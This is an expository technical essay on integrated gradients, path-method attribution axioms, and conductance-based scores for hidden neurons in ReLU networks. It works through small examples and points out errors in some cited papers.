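# Attribution axioms for hidden neurons and ReLU networks

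## Integrated gradients, path methods and their axioms

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model. For a trained network and one input, an attribution method assigns each input feature a number that represents how much the feature contributed to the output. The features are pixels for an image classifier and words or pieces of words for a text model. For example, when a network makes a diagnosis from a retinal scan, a doctor can use these numbers to see which part of the scan raised the score.

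Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced integrated gradients (IG), an influential method of this kind, in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. They argued from axioms, meaning properties that any sound attribution ought to have, because they found empirical tests unreliable. A common test is to alter the highest-scoring pixels and measure how far the output drops. But the output may drop because the altered image is unusual, and a poor result may reflect a badly behaved model rather than a bad method. They found no empirical test that could separate these causes. Evaluating attributions remains difficult. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite work by Krishna and colleagues in which the median rank correlation between different methods' explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The 2017 axioms also remain the usual standard for new methods.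 *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), which proposes a path method for features that depend on one another, proves that the method satisfies every axiom but one and explains why that one fails.

Sundararajan and colleagues wrote the axioms for scores on a network's inputs. Researchers have since extended IG to hidden neurons, the units between input and output. Many of the networks they study use rectified linear units (ReLUs), whose gradient is undefined at some points. It is unclear whether the axioms still apply in either setting.

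### Why a plain gradient fails

People credit a cause with an effect by imagining the cause absent, and in attribution for a network, a baseline input x′ represents that absence. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and has a score near zero, such as a black image, or an all-zero vector for a text model. The attributions depend on the baseline. For F(x1, x2) = x1·x2 at the input (1, 1), Sarpong and Commey compute IG scores of (1/2, 1/2) from the baseline (0, 0) and (0, 1) from the baseline (1, 0). Both results are correct because each explains the change from its own baseline to the input.

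The simplest candidate for an attribution is the gradient. In a linear model, a coefficient times the change in its feature gives exactly that feature's effect, so one might multiply each partial derivative of a network, taken at the input, by the distance the feature has moved from the baseline. The counterexample of Sundararajan and colleagues has one variable:

F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

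The function F rises with slope 1 from F(0) = 0 to F(1) = 1 and is flat after that. Between the baseline 0 and the input 2, the output rises from 0 to 1. Since x is the only variable, it must have caused the whole rise. But the slope at x = 2 is zero, so the gradient method gives x a score of 0 × 2 = 0. The unit has saturated, meaning that increasing x further no longer changes the output, although increasing it from 0 to 1 did.

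IG replaces the slope at the end of the path with the average slope along it. On the path x = 2t, with t running from 0 to 1, the slope is 1 while t < 1/2 and 0 afterwards, so its average is 1/2. Multiplying this average by the change in x, which is 2, gives a score of 1, equal to the full rise in the output. Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023) restate this example in *Integrated Decision Gradients* but report a score of 2, the result of multiplying the change in x by the slope of the rising half alone. That score is wrong because IG scores must add up to the change in output, which is 1 here.

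### Path methods

With several features there are many routes from baseline to input. Let γ(t) be a path with γ(0) = x′ and γ(1) = x. The path method for γ gives feature i the score

Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(γ(t)) · γᵢ′(t) dt,

where γᵢ′(t) is the speed at which coordinate i moves. At each instant the formula multiplies the sensitivity of the output to feature i by the movement of feature i, and then it adds up these products. IG is the path method for the straight line γ(t) = x′ + t(x − x′). On that line each coordinate moves at the constant speed xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which comes out of the integral:

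IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

The scores of any path method add up to the total change in output. To see this, follow the output along the path as a function of time alone, g(t) = F(γ(t)). By the chain rule,

g′(t) = Σᵢ ∂F/∂xᵢ(γ(t)) · γᵢ′(t).

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0) = F(x) − F(x′) on the left and the sum of the Aᵢ on the right. This is the fundamental theorem of line integrals, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) derives completeness from it in the same way. The argument needs the chain rule to hold at almost every moment of the path.

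The theorem fixes only the total attribution, which is the same for every path. The path determines how that total is divided among the features. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example F = min(x1, x2) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). IG follows the straight line, where x1 is always the smaller number, so it attributes the whole increase of 1 to x1. The Shapley–Shubik method, also from economics, switches the features one at a time from baseline value to input value and averages over all the orders. Whichever feature switches last produces the increase, so each receives 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective, but they note that Shapley–Shubik takes far more computation, since a 100 × 100 image has 10,000 features and therefore 10,000! orders, while IG needs 20 to 300 gradient evaluations.

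Later methods have used this freedom. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) lists variants that replace the straight line with a sequence of blurred images or with a path that avoids regions of high gradient. It also lists Expected Gradients, which averages IG over baselines drawn from the data. These variants keep completeness, but other changes to IG can lose it. Walker and colleagues observe that gradients from flat stretches of the path add noise to the scores, so they multiply each gradient by the output's rate of change at that point. In the one-variable example above, their formula gives 2 instead of 1. Doubling F also quadruples the scores. Their claim that the method keeps IG's axioms is therefore hard to accept for completeness and linearity.

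### The axioms

Six axioms recur in this literature. The table gives each with the usual reason for wanting it.

| Axiom | Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The scores sum to F(x) − F(x′). | Each score is then a definite share of the change, and its sign shows a rise or a fall. |
| Sensitivity(a) | If input and baseline differ in one feature only, and the outputs differ, that feature receives a nonzero score. | Nothing else can have caused the change. |
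| Implementation invariance | Two networks that compute the same function receive the same scores. | Training may reach the same function with different weights, and that accident should not alter the explanation. |
| Linearity | The scores for aF₁ + bF₂ are a times those for F₁ plus b times those for F₂. | An average of two models should receive the average of their scores. |
| Dummy, or Sensitivity(b) | A feature on which F does not depend receives zero. | A feature without effect has earned no credit. |
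| Symmetry preservation | If swapping two features never changes F, and the two are equal in the input and equal in the baseline, they receive equal scores. | Features with the same role and the same values leave no ground for a difference. |

Completeness for IG follows from the line-integral argument. It implies Sensitivity(a), because if only one feature differs from the baseline, that feature's attribution equals the entire change in output. Sarpong and Commey note that when several features differ, completeness guarantees only that at least one of them has a nonzero score. Linearity holds because differentiation and integration are both linear. If F does not depend on a feature, its partial derivative with respect to that feature is zero everywhere, so the integral is also zero. For symmetry, two features with equal baseline values and equal input values stay equal along the straight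 line, where a symmetric function has equal partial derivatives with respect to both, so their attributions are equal.

Implementation invariance holds because the formula contains nothing but the gradient of F, and the gradient belongs to the function, however a network computes it. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with two networks,

ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2)) and ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2)).

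The expressions inside the outer ReLU differ only when x1 < 1, where neither is positive, so the two networks' outputs agree everywhere. At the input (3, 1) with baseline (0, 0), both outputs are 1. In both networks, the outer unit switches on at t = 1/2, after which the gradient is (1, −1), so IG gives (3/2, −1/2). DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, two earlier methods that pass scores backward through a network layer by layer, give the two networks different scores. Sundararajan and colleagues say this happens because these methods replace derivatives with finite differences, for which the chain rule does not hold in general.

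These results concern the exact integral, but in practice a program averages the gradient at m points on the line, so the sum of the scores differs slightly from F(x) − F(x′). *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that this gap equals the numerical integration error. Sundararajan and colleagues advise users to compare the two values and add points when they differ.

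### The cost-sharing rule behind the formula

IG has the same formula as the Aumann–Shapley rule, an older method for dividing the cost of a shared facility among agents when that cost depends on the quantities they demand. The rule charges each agent the quantity demanded times the average marginal cost of that agent's demand, as all demands grow in proportion from zero to their actual levels. Sarpong and Commey write out both formulas and show that they match when input features replace agents, distances from the baseline replace demands, and the network's output replaces the cost. Aumann and Shapley published the underlying theory of games in 1974. According to *The Aumann-Shapley prices* (2009), Billera, Heath and Raanan first applied it in 1978, to set telephone rates that divide the cost of the service among its users. A few years later, *Allocation of Shared Costs* established that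 exactly one procedure has four desirable properties, an early model for the axiomatic defence of IG. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) then used a cost-sharing model to attribute a change in any function's value to its variables. Completeness corresponds to the requirement that the charges cover the cost. Implementation invariance needs no counterpart, because economists work with the cost function directly. The 2017 paper also used a theorem from *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing* (Friedman, 2004) to argue that only path methods satisfy the main axioms, but later authors have disputed this uniqueness claim with counterexamples.

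### ReLU networks and a small example

A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Its slope is 0 to the left of zero and 1 to the right, and it has no slope at zero. A ReLU network alternates layers of these units with affine maps (weighted sums plus constants), so it computes a continuous function made of flat pieces that meet at creases. A kink is a point on a crease, where the network has no gradient. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) calls it a breakpoint, defined as a point with no neighbourhood on which the function is affine. A linear region is a set of inputs on which the network computes a single affine function, though Stargalla and colleagues found six non-equivalent definitions of the term in use. Some authors separate regions by which neurons are active and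 others by the function alone. These approaches can give different regions because a neuron can switch without affecting the output. For this reason, as *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) notes, there are always at least as many activation regions (sets of inputs with the same active neurons) as linear regions.

To discuss hidden neurons one also needs a notation for cutting a network in two. Write F = G∘H, where H maps the input to the activations of a chosen hidden layer and G maps those activations to the output. The following network is small enough to check by hand:

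F(x1, x2) = ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1), with h1 = ReLU(x1) and h2 = ReLU(2·x2 − 1).

Here H(x1, x2) = (h1, h2) and G(h1, h2) = ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1). Both hidden units and F equal 0 at the baseline (0, 0) and 1 at the input (1, 1). The three ReLUs produce seven activation regions but only four linear regions, because four of the activation regions lie inside the region where F is zero. On the four linear regions, F equals 0, x1 − 1, 2·x2 − 2 or x1 + 2·x2 − 2.

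IG moves both inputs together, x1 = x2 = t.

| Stretch of the path | h1 | h2 | F | ∂F/∂x1 | ∂F/∂x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 < t < 1/2 | t | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 < t < 2/3 | t | 2t − 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2/3 < t < 1 | t | 2t − 1 | 3t − 2 | 1 | 2 |

The outer unit becomes active only when h1 + h2 exceeds 1, that is when t + (2t − 1) > 1, or t > 2/3. Over the last third of the path the partial derivatives are 1 and 2, and before that they are zero. Each input moves a distance of 1, so

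IG₁ = 1 × 1/3 = 1/3 and IG₂ = 2 × 1/3 = 2/3.

The scores sum to 1, as completeness requires. The plain gradient at (1, 1) would give (1, 2), which sums to three times the true change, so a gradient taken at the endpoint can overstate the credit as well as miss it. Shapley–Shubik would give (1/2, 1/2), since F is still 0 at (1, 0) and at (0, 1). In a numerical version of IG with 20 evenly spaced points, the outer unit is active at seven of them and the scores are (0.35, 0.70), which exceed the true total by 0.05 because of integration error.

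These scores are for the inputs x1 and x2. A user may also want to know how much of the rise passed through h1 and how much through h2. Conductance, an extension of IG to hidden neurons, is one way to compute this. But h1 and h2 are specific to this implementation of F, and another network could compute the same function without them. They also don't follow a straight line when the inputs do, since h2 stays at zero until t = 1/2 and then rises twice as fast as h1. These differences raise the question of what axioms for inputs require of scores for h1 and h2.

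The path also passed through a kink at t = 2/3, where F has no gradient. A single point does not affect the integral, but a path can also run along a kink. Sundararajan and colleagues assume that the points where the partial derivatives are discontinuous have measure zero, meaning that they fill no volume in the input space. A straight line fills no volume either, so the assumption does not prevent the path from running along these points. Economists faced the same problem with the Aumann–Shapley rule, which requires a differentiable cost function. Haimanko (2001), in *Cost sharing*, points out that typical cost functions are not differentiable everywhere. What happens to IG and its axioms when the gradient is missing along a whole stretch of the path?

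## Conductance: following an attribution through a hidden layer

In a layered network, an input can affect the output only through the hidden neurons, so we can trace each input's IG score through a hidden layer and calculate how much passes through each neuron. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) does this with the chain rule and calls the amount that passes through a neuron its conductance.

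### From input scores to neuron scores

Cut the network at a hidden layer, F = G∘H, and let hⱼ stand for the activation of neuron j in that layer. Input i can affect F by way of every neuron in the layer, and the chain rule adds up these routes:

∂F/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ ∂G/∂hⱼ · ∂Hⱼ/∂xᵢ.

Each term is the part of the sensitivity that runs through one neuron. Dhamdhere and colleagues put a single term into the IG formula in place of the whole derivative. In the notation of Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, the flow from input i through neuron j is

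IGᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂G/∂hⱼ(H(γ(t))) · ∂Hⱼ/∂xᵢ(γ(t)) dt,

where γ is again the straight line from baseline to input.

These flows form a table with one row per input and one column per neuron. Row i sums to IGᵢ, because we can move the sum over neurons inside the integral, where it equals ∂F/∂xᵢ by the chain rule. Column j sums to neuron j's total conductance, Condⱼ = Σᵢ IGᵢⱼ.

A linear network shows how the entries can behave. Let F(x1, x2) = x1, computed as u + v with u = (x1 + x2)/2 and v = (x1 − x2)/2. For the baseline (0, 0) and the input (3, 1), the flows are:

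| | Through u | Through v | IG score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 3/2 | 3/2 | 3 |
| x2 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 0 |
| Total conductance | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The output does not depend on x2, and IG gives x2 a score of zero, as the dummy axiom requires. But the flow from x2 is 1/2 through u and -1/2 through v, which sum to zero. The dummy axiom therefore holds for the row totals but can fail for individual entries.

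Dhamdhere and colleagues used these entries to interpret neurons in Inception, an image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. They scaled each pixel of an image by its flow through one filter, a group of neurons that apply the same weights at different positions. One filter in an early layer highlighted glare and one in a later layer highlighted red regions, in several images each. Such a picture shows which pixels act on the output through the filter, but some of those pixels may have no net effect because other filters can cancel their contribution.

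### Conductance is a path method

The full table is expensive to compute, since every entry needs the derivative of a neuron with respect to an input. Dhamdhere and colleagues limited one experiment to 100 images for this reason. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that total conductance can do without those derivatives. Their proof starts from the definition,

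Condⱼ = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂G/∂hⱼ · ∂Hⱼ/∂xᵢ dt,

and has four steps.

1. On the straight line, coordinate i moves at the constant speed γᵢ′(t) = xᵢ − x′ᵢ. Replace the factor in front of the integral by γᵢ′(t) and move it inside.
2. The sum over inputs is finite, so it can move inside the integral too.
3. The derivative ∂G/∂hⱼ is the same for every input, so it comes out of the sum:

   Condⱼ = ∫₀¹ ∂G/∂hⱼ · ( Σᵢ ∂Hⱼ/∂xᵢ · γᵢ′(t) ) dt.

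4. By the chain rule, the bracket is the speed at which neuron j's activation changes as the input moves along the line. With hⱼ(t) = Hⱼ(γ(t)),

   Condⱼ = ∫₀¹ ∂G/∂hⱼ(h(t)) · hⱼ′(t) dt.

The last line is the formula for a path method applied to G, where the path is the curve h(t) = H(γ(t)) from the layer's activations at the baseline to its activations at the input. This curve can bend, and Lundstrom and colleagues point out that it need not be monotone, since a neuron's activation can rise and then fall while every input moves in one direction.

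To compute the integral, Shrikumar and colleagues take n steps along the input line, with x⁽ᵏ⁾ = x′ + (k/n)(x − x′), and multiply each gradient by the neuron's actual step:

Condⱼ ≈ Σₖ₌₁ⁿ ∂G/∂hⱼ(H(x⁽ᵏ⁾)) · [Hⱼ(x⁽ᵏ⁾) − Hⱼ(x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾)].

At each point, one backward pass gives the gradients for all neurons in the layer, so the method takes about as much computation as ordinary IG. On a handwritten-digit classifier, it took 564 seconds with 10 steps and 1,083 seconds with 100. DeepLIFT took about 15 seconds, although Shrikumar and colleagues say that better batching would narrow the gap. *Model Specific Task Similarity for Vision Language Model Selection via Layer Conductance* (2026) uses the path form to score the layers of large models without computing gradients at the inputs.

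Shrikumar and colleagues named their formulation Neuron Integrated Gradients, which now causes confusion because Captum, a software library of attribution methods, uses the name for a different method. In Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions*, Neuron Integrated Gradients means ordinary IG with a neuron's activation as the output, which scores the inputs for their effect on that neuron. Captum calls the quantity that Shrikumar and colleagues compute layer conductance. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls conductance "arguably the most principled application of IG to internals", but a notation error in its integral has the hidden activation moving in a straight line, which would define a different method. The paper's finite sum correctly uses the neuron's actual steps.

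The formula is easy to apply to the example network, F = ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1), whose outer unit is active only over the last third of the path. There ∂G/∂h1 = ∂G/∂h2 = 1, while h1 moves at speed 1 and h2 at speed 2, so

Cond₁ = 1 × 1/3 = 1/3 and Cond₂ = 2 × 1/3 = 2/3.

These equal the IG scores of x1 and x2, because each hidden neuron depends on only one input.

### Completeness, linearity and zero scores

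Conductance is complete in every layer. The line-integral argument for inputs applies to G along the curve h(t):

Σⱼ Condⱼ = ∫₀¹ d/dt G(h(t)) dt = G(h(1)) − G(h(0)) = F(x) − F(x′).

Dhamdhere and colleagues reach the same result from the table of flows. Its row totals are IG scores, which add up to the change in output. As with IG, the argument needs the chain rule to hold at almost every point on the path, but here it must hold for both halves of the network. The argument works wherever the network is cut, so the total is the same for early and late layers. Dhamdhere and colleagues connect this to the layerwise conservation principle, which comes from work on layer-wise relevance propagation and requires that no evidence be lost between layers.

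However, conductances add up to the full change only across a complete cut. Many modern networks have connections that skip a layer, and the neurons in that layer then account for only part of the change. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) illustrates this for a small transformer, the architecture behind current language models. It marks complete cuts, which are sets of connections that are together necessary and sufficient to produce the output, and each one includes the connections that skip over a component.

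Linearity holds for the same reason as in IG if the two output functions share the hidden layer H. Dhamdhere and colleagues describe the narrower case where the output is a·h1 + b·h2. The derivative with respect to h1 is then the constant a, so Cond₁ = a·(h1(1) − h1(0)), the coefficient times the neuron's total change. They regard this as a sanity check because the right answer for a linear output is undisputed.

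Two further properties concern neurons that should receive nothing.

- If changing neuron j's activation never changes the output, then ∂G/∂hⱼ = 0 everywhere and Condⱼ = 0.
- If changing the inputs never changes neuron j's activation, then hⱼ′(t) = 0 throughout and Condⱼ = 0.

A conductance of zero can mean that a neuron plays no part in the computation, or that its effects cancel for this particular baseline and input. In the earlier linear network with u and v, the neuron v = (x1 − x2)/2 stays at zero along the whole line when the input is (1, 1). Its total conductance is zero because the flow of 1/2 from x1 cancels the flow of −1/2 from x2.

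Completeness also does not guarantee that a neuron's score equals the drop in output when that neuron is removed. In the example network, returning h1 to its baseline value of 0 gives ReLU(0 + 1 − 1) = 0, which removes the entire increase of 1. Returning h2 to 0 does the same. The two removal effects add up to 2, while the conductances 1/3 and 2/3 add up to 1. Redundant neurons produce the opposite mismatch. If G = min(h1 + h2, 1) and both activations rise from 0 to 1, removing either neuron alone leaves the output at 1, although their conductances must still sum to 1. Shrikumar and colleagues acknowledge that the scores of a layer add up to the effect of returning all its neurons to their baseline activations, but that this equality does not carry over to a subset of them. Ablation experiments are needed to determine how closely the two quantities agree in a trained network.

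The two are equal when the output is a sum of separate functions, G = g₁(h₁) + g₂(h₂) + … . Then ∂G/∂hⱼ depends only on hⱼ, and the integral is gⱼ(hⱼ(1)) − gⱼ(hⱼ(0)). The output falls by this amount when neuron j returns to its baseline activation.

### A straight path through the hidden layer

One can also leave the inputs aside and treat the hidden layer as the input layer of G. Layer integrated gradients applies IG to G along the straight line between the layer's baseline and actual activations:

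LayerIGⱼ = (hⱼ(1) − hⱼ(0)) · ∫₀¹ ∂G/∂hⱼ(h(0) + s(h(1) − h(0))) ds.

Captum's implementation follows this definition. It evaluates the layer once at the baseline and once at the input, then runs ordinary IG between the two results. Arora and colleagues use a closely related technique called IG-activations, which they describe as IG with the neuron treated as an input variable.

In the example network both activations rise from 0 to 1, so the straight line passes through the points (s, s). The outer unit switches on when 2s > 1, which leaves half of the path, so each neuron receives 1 × 1/2 = 1/2. Conductance gave 1/3 to h1 and 2/3 to h2. The results differ because the attributions depend on how much of each activation's rise remains when the outer unit switches on. On the straight path, half of each rise remains, while on the bent path one third of h1's rise and two thirds of h2's remain,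 because h2 starts rising later.

The bent path has the advantage that every point on it is the layer's response to some input. Points on the straight path may not be. In the example network they are, since the input (0.5, 0.75), for example, produces the activations (0.5, 0.5). But if a single input x feeds both neurons, so that h1 = ReLU(x) and h2 = ReLU(2x − 1), then going from x = 0 to x = 1 gives h1 and h2 all the same scores as before, yet no input produces (0.5, 0.5), because h2 is always 0 when h1 is 0.5. The straight line meets the activations that the network can produce only at its two ends, so layer integrated gradients averages the gradient of G over points that have no bearing on how the network treats any input. The online essay *Interpretability* gives this kind of departure from the subspace where activations usually lie as an example of how an attribution method can mislead.

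Conductance only partly avoids the problem. Its activations come from inputs on the line between the baseline and the original input. For an image with a black baseline, these inputs are darkened copies of the image, which are possible inputs but may be unlike anything in the training data.

The two methods agree if no neuron in H switches on or off along the input line, because H is then affine on that line and its curve is straight. They also agree when G is a sum of separate functions of the neurons, because each score then depends only on the end points.

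A third method mixes the two. It averages the gradient over the bent path but multiplies the average by the neuron's total change:

(hⱼ(1) − hⱼ(0)) · ∫₀¹ ∂G/∂hⱼ(h(t)) dt.

This formula is common in circuit discovery, the search for the parts of a language model that perform a given task. Wu and colleagues identify it as the score used in EAP-IG, which they call the current state of the art. Arora and colleagues regret that recent benchmarks of attribution methods do not use conductance. They consider the formula a reasonable approximation to conductance if the neuron's activation changes at a roughly constant rate. Otherwise, the formula can lose completeness. In the example network, the average gradient is 1/3 for both neurons and each changes by 1, so the scores are (1/3, 1/3) and a third of the output is missing.

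Wu and colleagues prove that conductance satisfies a property called additive order preservation and that the mixture does not. The property applies to outputs that are sums of branches. It requires one branch to receive a larger score than another, in absolute value, exactly when returning it to its baseline value would change the output more. Conductance satisfies this because each branch's score equals the change in output when that branch is reset. To see how the mixture fails, let F = y1² + y2 with y1 = x² and y2 = 0.8x, and let x go from 0 to 1. The first branch contributes 1 and the second 0.8. The gradient with respect to y1 is 2x², which averages 2/3, so the mixture scores the branches 2/3 and 0.8 and ranks them in the wrong order. Layer integrated gradients ranks them correctly, since it agrees with conductance on sums of branches. The theorem is therefore a reason to avoid the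 mixture, but not a reason to prefer the bent path of conductance to the straight path of layer integrated gradients.

In practice, the correction seems to make circuits somewhat more stable. Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from the same dataset, searched for a circuit with each set, and measured how much the four circuits overlapped. Across GPT-2 and Pythia models, the circuits found with conductance overlapped more than those found with the mixture, or about as much. Wu and colleagues believe the better ranking explains this, but the overlap figures alone do not establish the cause.

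### Activation, gradient × activation and internal influence

Dhamdhere and colleagues compared conductance with three simpler scores. The first is the neuron's activation at the input. The second is gradient × activation, the product hⱼ · ∂G/∂hⱼ, also evaluated at the input. The third is internal influence, the gradient averaged along the path:

IntInfⱼ = ∫₀¹ ∂G/∂hⱼ(h(t)) dt.

Internal influence belongs to a broader family of measures that Leino and colleagues introduced in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018). These measures average the partial derivative at a chosen cut of the network over any distribution of inputs. Dhamdhere and colleagues use the points on the straight line between the baseline and the input.

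For the example network, where the output rises by 1, the scores are:

| Method | h1 | h2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Gradient × activation | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Internal influence | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Average gradient × total change | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Layer integrated gradients | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Conductance | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

People can disagree about the right way to divide an attribution between two neurons. Dhamdhere and colleagues therefore use networks with a single hidden neuron y, which must be responsible for the entire change in output. The first three rows of the table are based on their cases, and the last row illustrates their remark about activations. The baseline is x = 0 throughout.

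| Hidden neuron | Output | Input | Change in output | Activation | Gradient × activation | Internal influence | Conductance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = 2x | min(y, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| y = x | max(y − 1, 0) | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| y = −x | y | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| y = ReLU(x) | −y | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The first row shows saturation, where gradient × activation fails just as the plain gradient does for inputs. (The paper prints max(y, 1), which would not be saturated at this input.) In the second row, gradient × activation overshoots. The output has only just begun to rise, but the score is the same as if the slope had been 1 all the way from y = 0. The printed example also needs correcting because it places the input slightly below 1, where the gradient and the score are both zero. Both failures arise because the gradient at one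 point gives little information about the rest of the path. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) raises the related concern that gradient × activation is prone to noisy fluctuations when evaluated locally.

Internal influence takes the whole path into account but omits the neuron's own change. In the third row, y falls from 0 to −1, which lowers the output by 1. The gradient of the output with respect to y is 1 throughout, so internal influence is +1 even though the neuron lowered the output. Conductance multiplies the same gradient by hⱼ′(t) = −1 and gives the correct sign. Dhamdhere and colleagues also found wrong signs in a trained sentiment classifier. They attribute the errors to the factors that internal influence omits, one of which was mostly negative in that network. As Shrikumar and colleagues note, internal influence also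 ignores the scale of a neuron's activations, so a neuron that barely changes can outrank one that changes a lot.

Whether this counts as an error depends on how the score is used. Internal influence is an average derivative, so it measures sensitivity, and in the third row a higher y would mean a higher output. But the score fails as a share of the change in output between baseline and input, which is what the completeness axiom concerns.

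Activation alone is the least justified measure, because it does not use G. The activation of a ReLU is never negative, so in the last row the neuron scores +1 although it lowers the output. Dhamdhere and colleagues say that gradient × activation and internal influence satisfy linearity, and with both methods, the score for a sum of output functions is indeed the sum of the scores for each function. But for the linear output a·h1 + b·h2, internal influence gives a and b, whatever the neurons' activations. Gradient × activation gives a·h1 and b·h2, which matches the true contributions only if both activations are zero at the baseline.

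### Scores for a patch of the input

An IG heatmap often highlights a region, such as the face in a photograph of a person. Lundstrom and colleagues wanted to know which hidden neurons are responsible for such a region. The table of flows already contains the answer. For a set S of input features, they add up the flows from those features only:

IG(S, j) = Σ_{i∈S} IGᵢⱼ = ∫₀¹ ∂G/∂hⱼ(h(t)) · Σ_{i∈S} ∂Hⱼ/∂xᵢ(γ(t)) · (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) dt.

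If S contains every feature, this is total conductance. For any S, the scores of the neurons in the layer add up to the sum of the IG scores of the features in S. In the linear example with u and v, the patch S = {x2} gives u a score of 1/2 and v a score of −1/2, which add up to x2's IG score of zero.

The shortcut of Shrikumar and colleagues does not apply directly. The inner sum now covers only part of the inputs, so it is no longer the speed of the neuron along the path. Lundstrom and colleagues observe that it is still a directional derivative. Let d be the vector with entries xᵢ − x′ᵢ inside the patch and 0 outside, let ‖d‖ be its length, and let e = d/‖d‖ be the unit vector in its direction. The inner sum is ‖d‖ times the slope of Hⱼ in the direction e, and a small step in that direction approximates the slope:

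IG(S, j) ≈ ‖d‖ · Σₖ₌₁ᴺ ∂G/∂hⱼ(H(γ(k/N))) · [Hⱼ(γ(k/N) + e/N) − Hⱼ(γ(k/N))].

The whole image still moves along the straight line from baseline to input. At each of the N points, the method also changes only the patch slightly and records how each neuron responds. This takes two evaluations of H and one backward pass through G per point, however many pixels the patch contains. To choose N, Lundstrom and colleagues suggest computing the scores for the patch and for the rest of the image, and checking that they add up to the neuron's total conductance.

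They tried the method on a photograph of two traffic lights, with the patch drawn around the light on the right. When they removed the neurons that scored highest for the patch, the IG heatmap shifted to the light on the left. The method also extends to groups of neurons, by summing their flows, and to chains of neurons in successive layers, where each further layer adds one more chain-rule factor to the integral.

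## Implementation invariance when the attributed units are hidden neurons

Implementation invariance requires that two networks computing the same function receive the same scores. This is easy to check for input features because both networks have the same inputs, so the score of x1 in one can be compared with the score of x1 in the other. Hidden neurons belong to a particular network, so comparing their scores requires first matching the neurons of one network to those of the other, and sometimes a neuron has no match.

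### Equivalent networks without matching neurons

Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, gives a pair of networks with three hidden neurons each:

F(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 2) + ReLU(−x1 − 1) + ReLU(−x2 − 1) − 6,

F(x1, x2) = ReLU(2 − x1 − x2) + ReLU(x1 + 1) + ReLU(x2 + 1) − 10.

The two networks compute the same function because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z for every number z. Subtracting the second network's neurons from the first's therefore gives (x1 + x2 − 2) + (−x1 − 1) + (−x2 − 1) = −4, which cancels the difference of 4 between the constants. Yet each neuron in the first network is active on the opposite side of a line from its counterpart in the second.

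On the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), all three neurons of the first network stay at zero, so their conductances are (0, 0, 0). In the second network, the first neuron's activation falls from 2 to 0 and the other two rise from 1 to 2. The output adds them up, so the conductances are (−2, 1, 1). F equals −6 along the whole path, so both sets sum to zero, as completeness requires, and IG gives both inputs a score of zero in either network. Both sets of conductances are correct, and they differ because the two networks compute the same constant in different ways.

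Equivalent networks can even differ in depth. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) constructs two equivalent networks, one with two hidden layers and the other with one, so at least one hidden layer in the deeper network has no counterpart in the shallower one.

In networks with one hidden layer, such cases depend on coincidences among the weights. Ramakrishnan proves that an arbitrarily small change of weights can turn any one-hidden-layer network into one whose only equivalents of the same size come from reordering its neurons or rescaling them by positive factors. In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) call a network identifiable if reordering and rescaling are the only ways to change its weights without changing its function. They show that every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two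 neurons in each hidden layer has identifiable networks that stay identifiable under any small change of weights. But they also construct deeper networks that have no redundant neurons and still aren't identifiable, even after small changes of weights, so removing redundant neurons is not a general solution.

### An invariance that can hold

A workable version of the axiom fixes how the network is split at the hidden layer, F = G∘H, and requires the layer's scores to depend only on the functions G and H, not on the code that computes them. Conductance satisfies this version because its path formula contains only the gradient of G and the curve h(t) that the activations follow. Both are the same for any two programs that compute G and H, provided the derivatives exist along the path. At a kink, the value that software substitutes for the missing derivative can depend on the code.

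The requirement is weak. Layer integrated gradients, internal influence and gradient × activation also satisfy it, because they use only G, H and the gradient of G. But it excludes methods that use G's internal computations, such as DeepLIFT.

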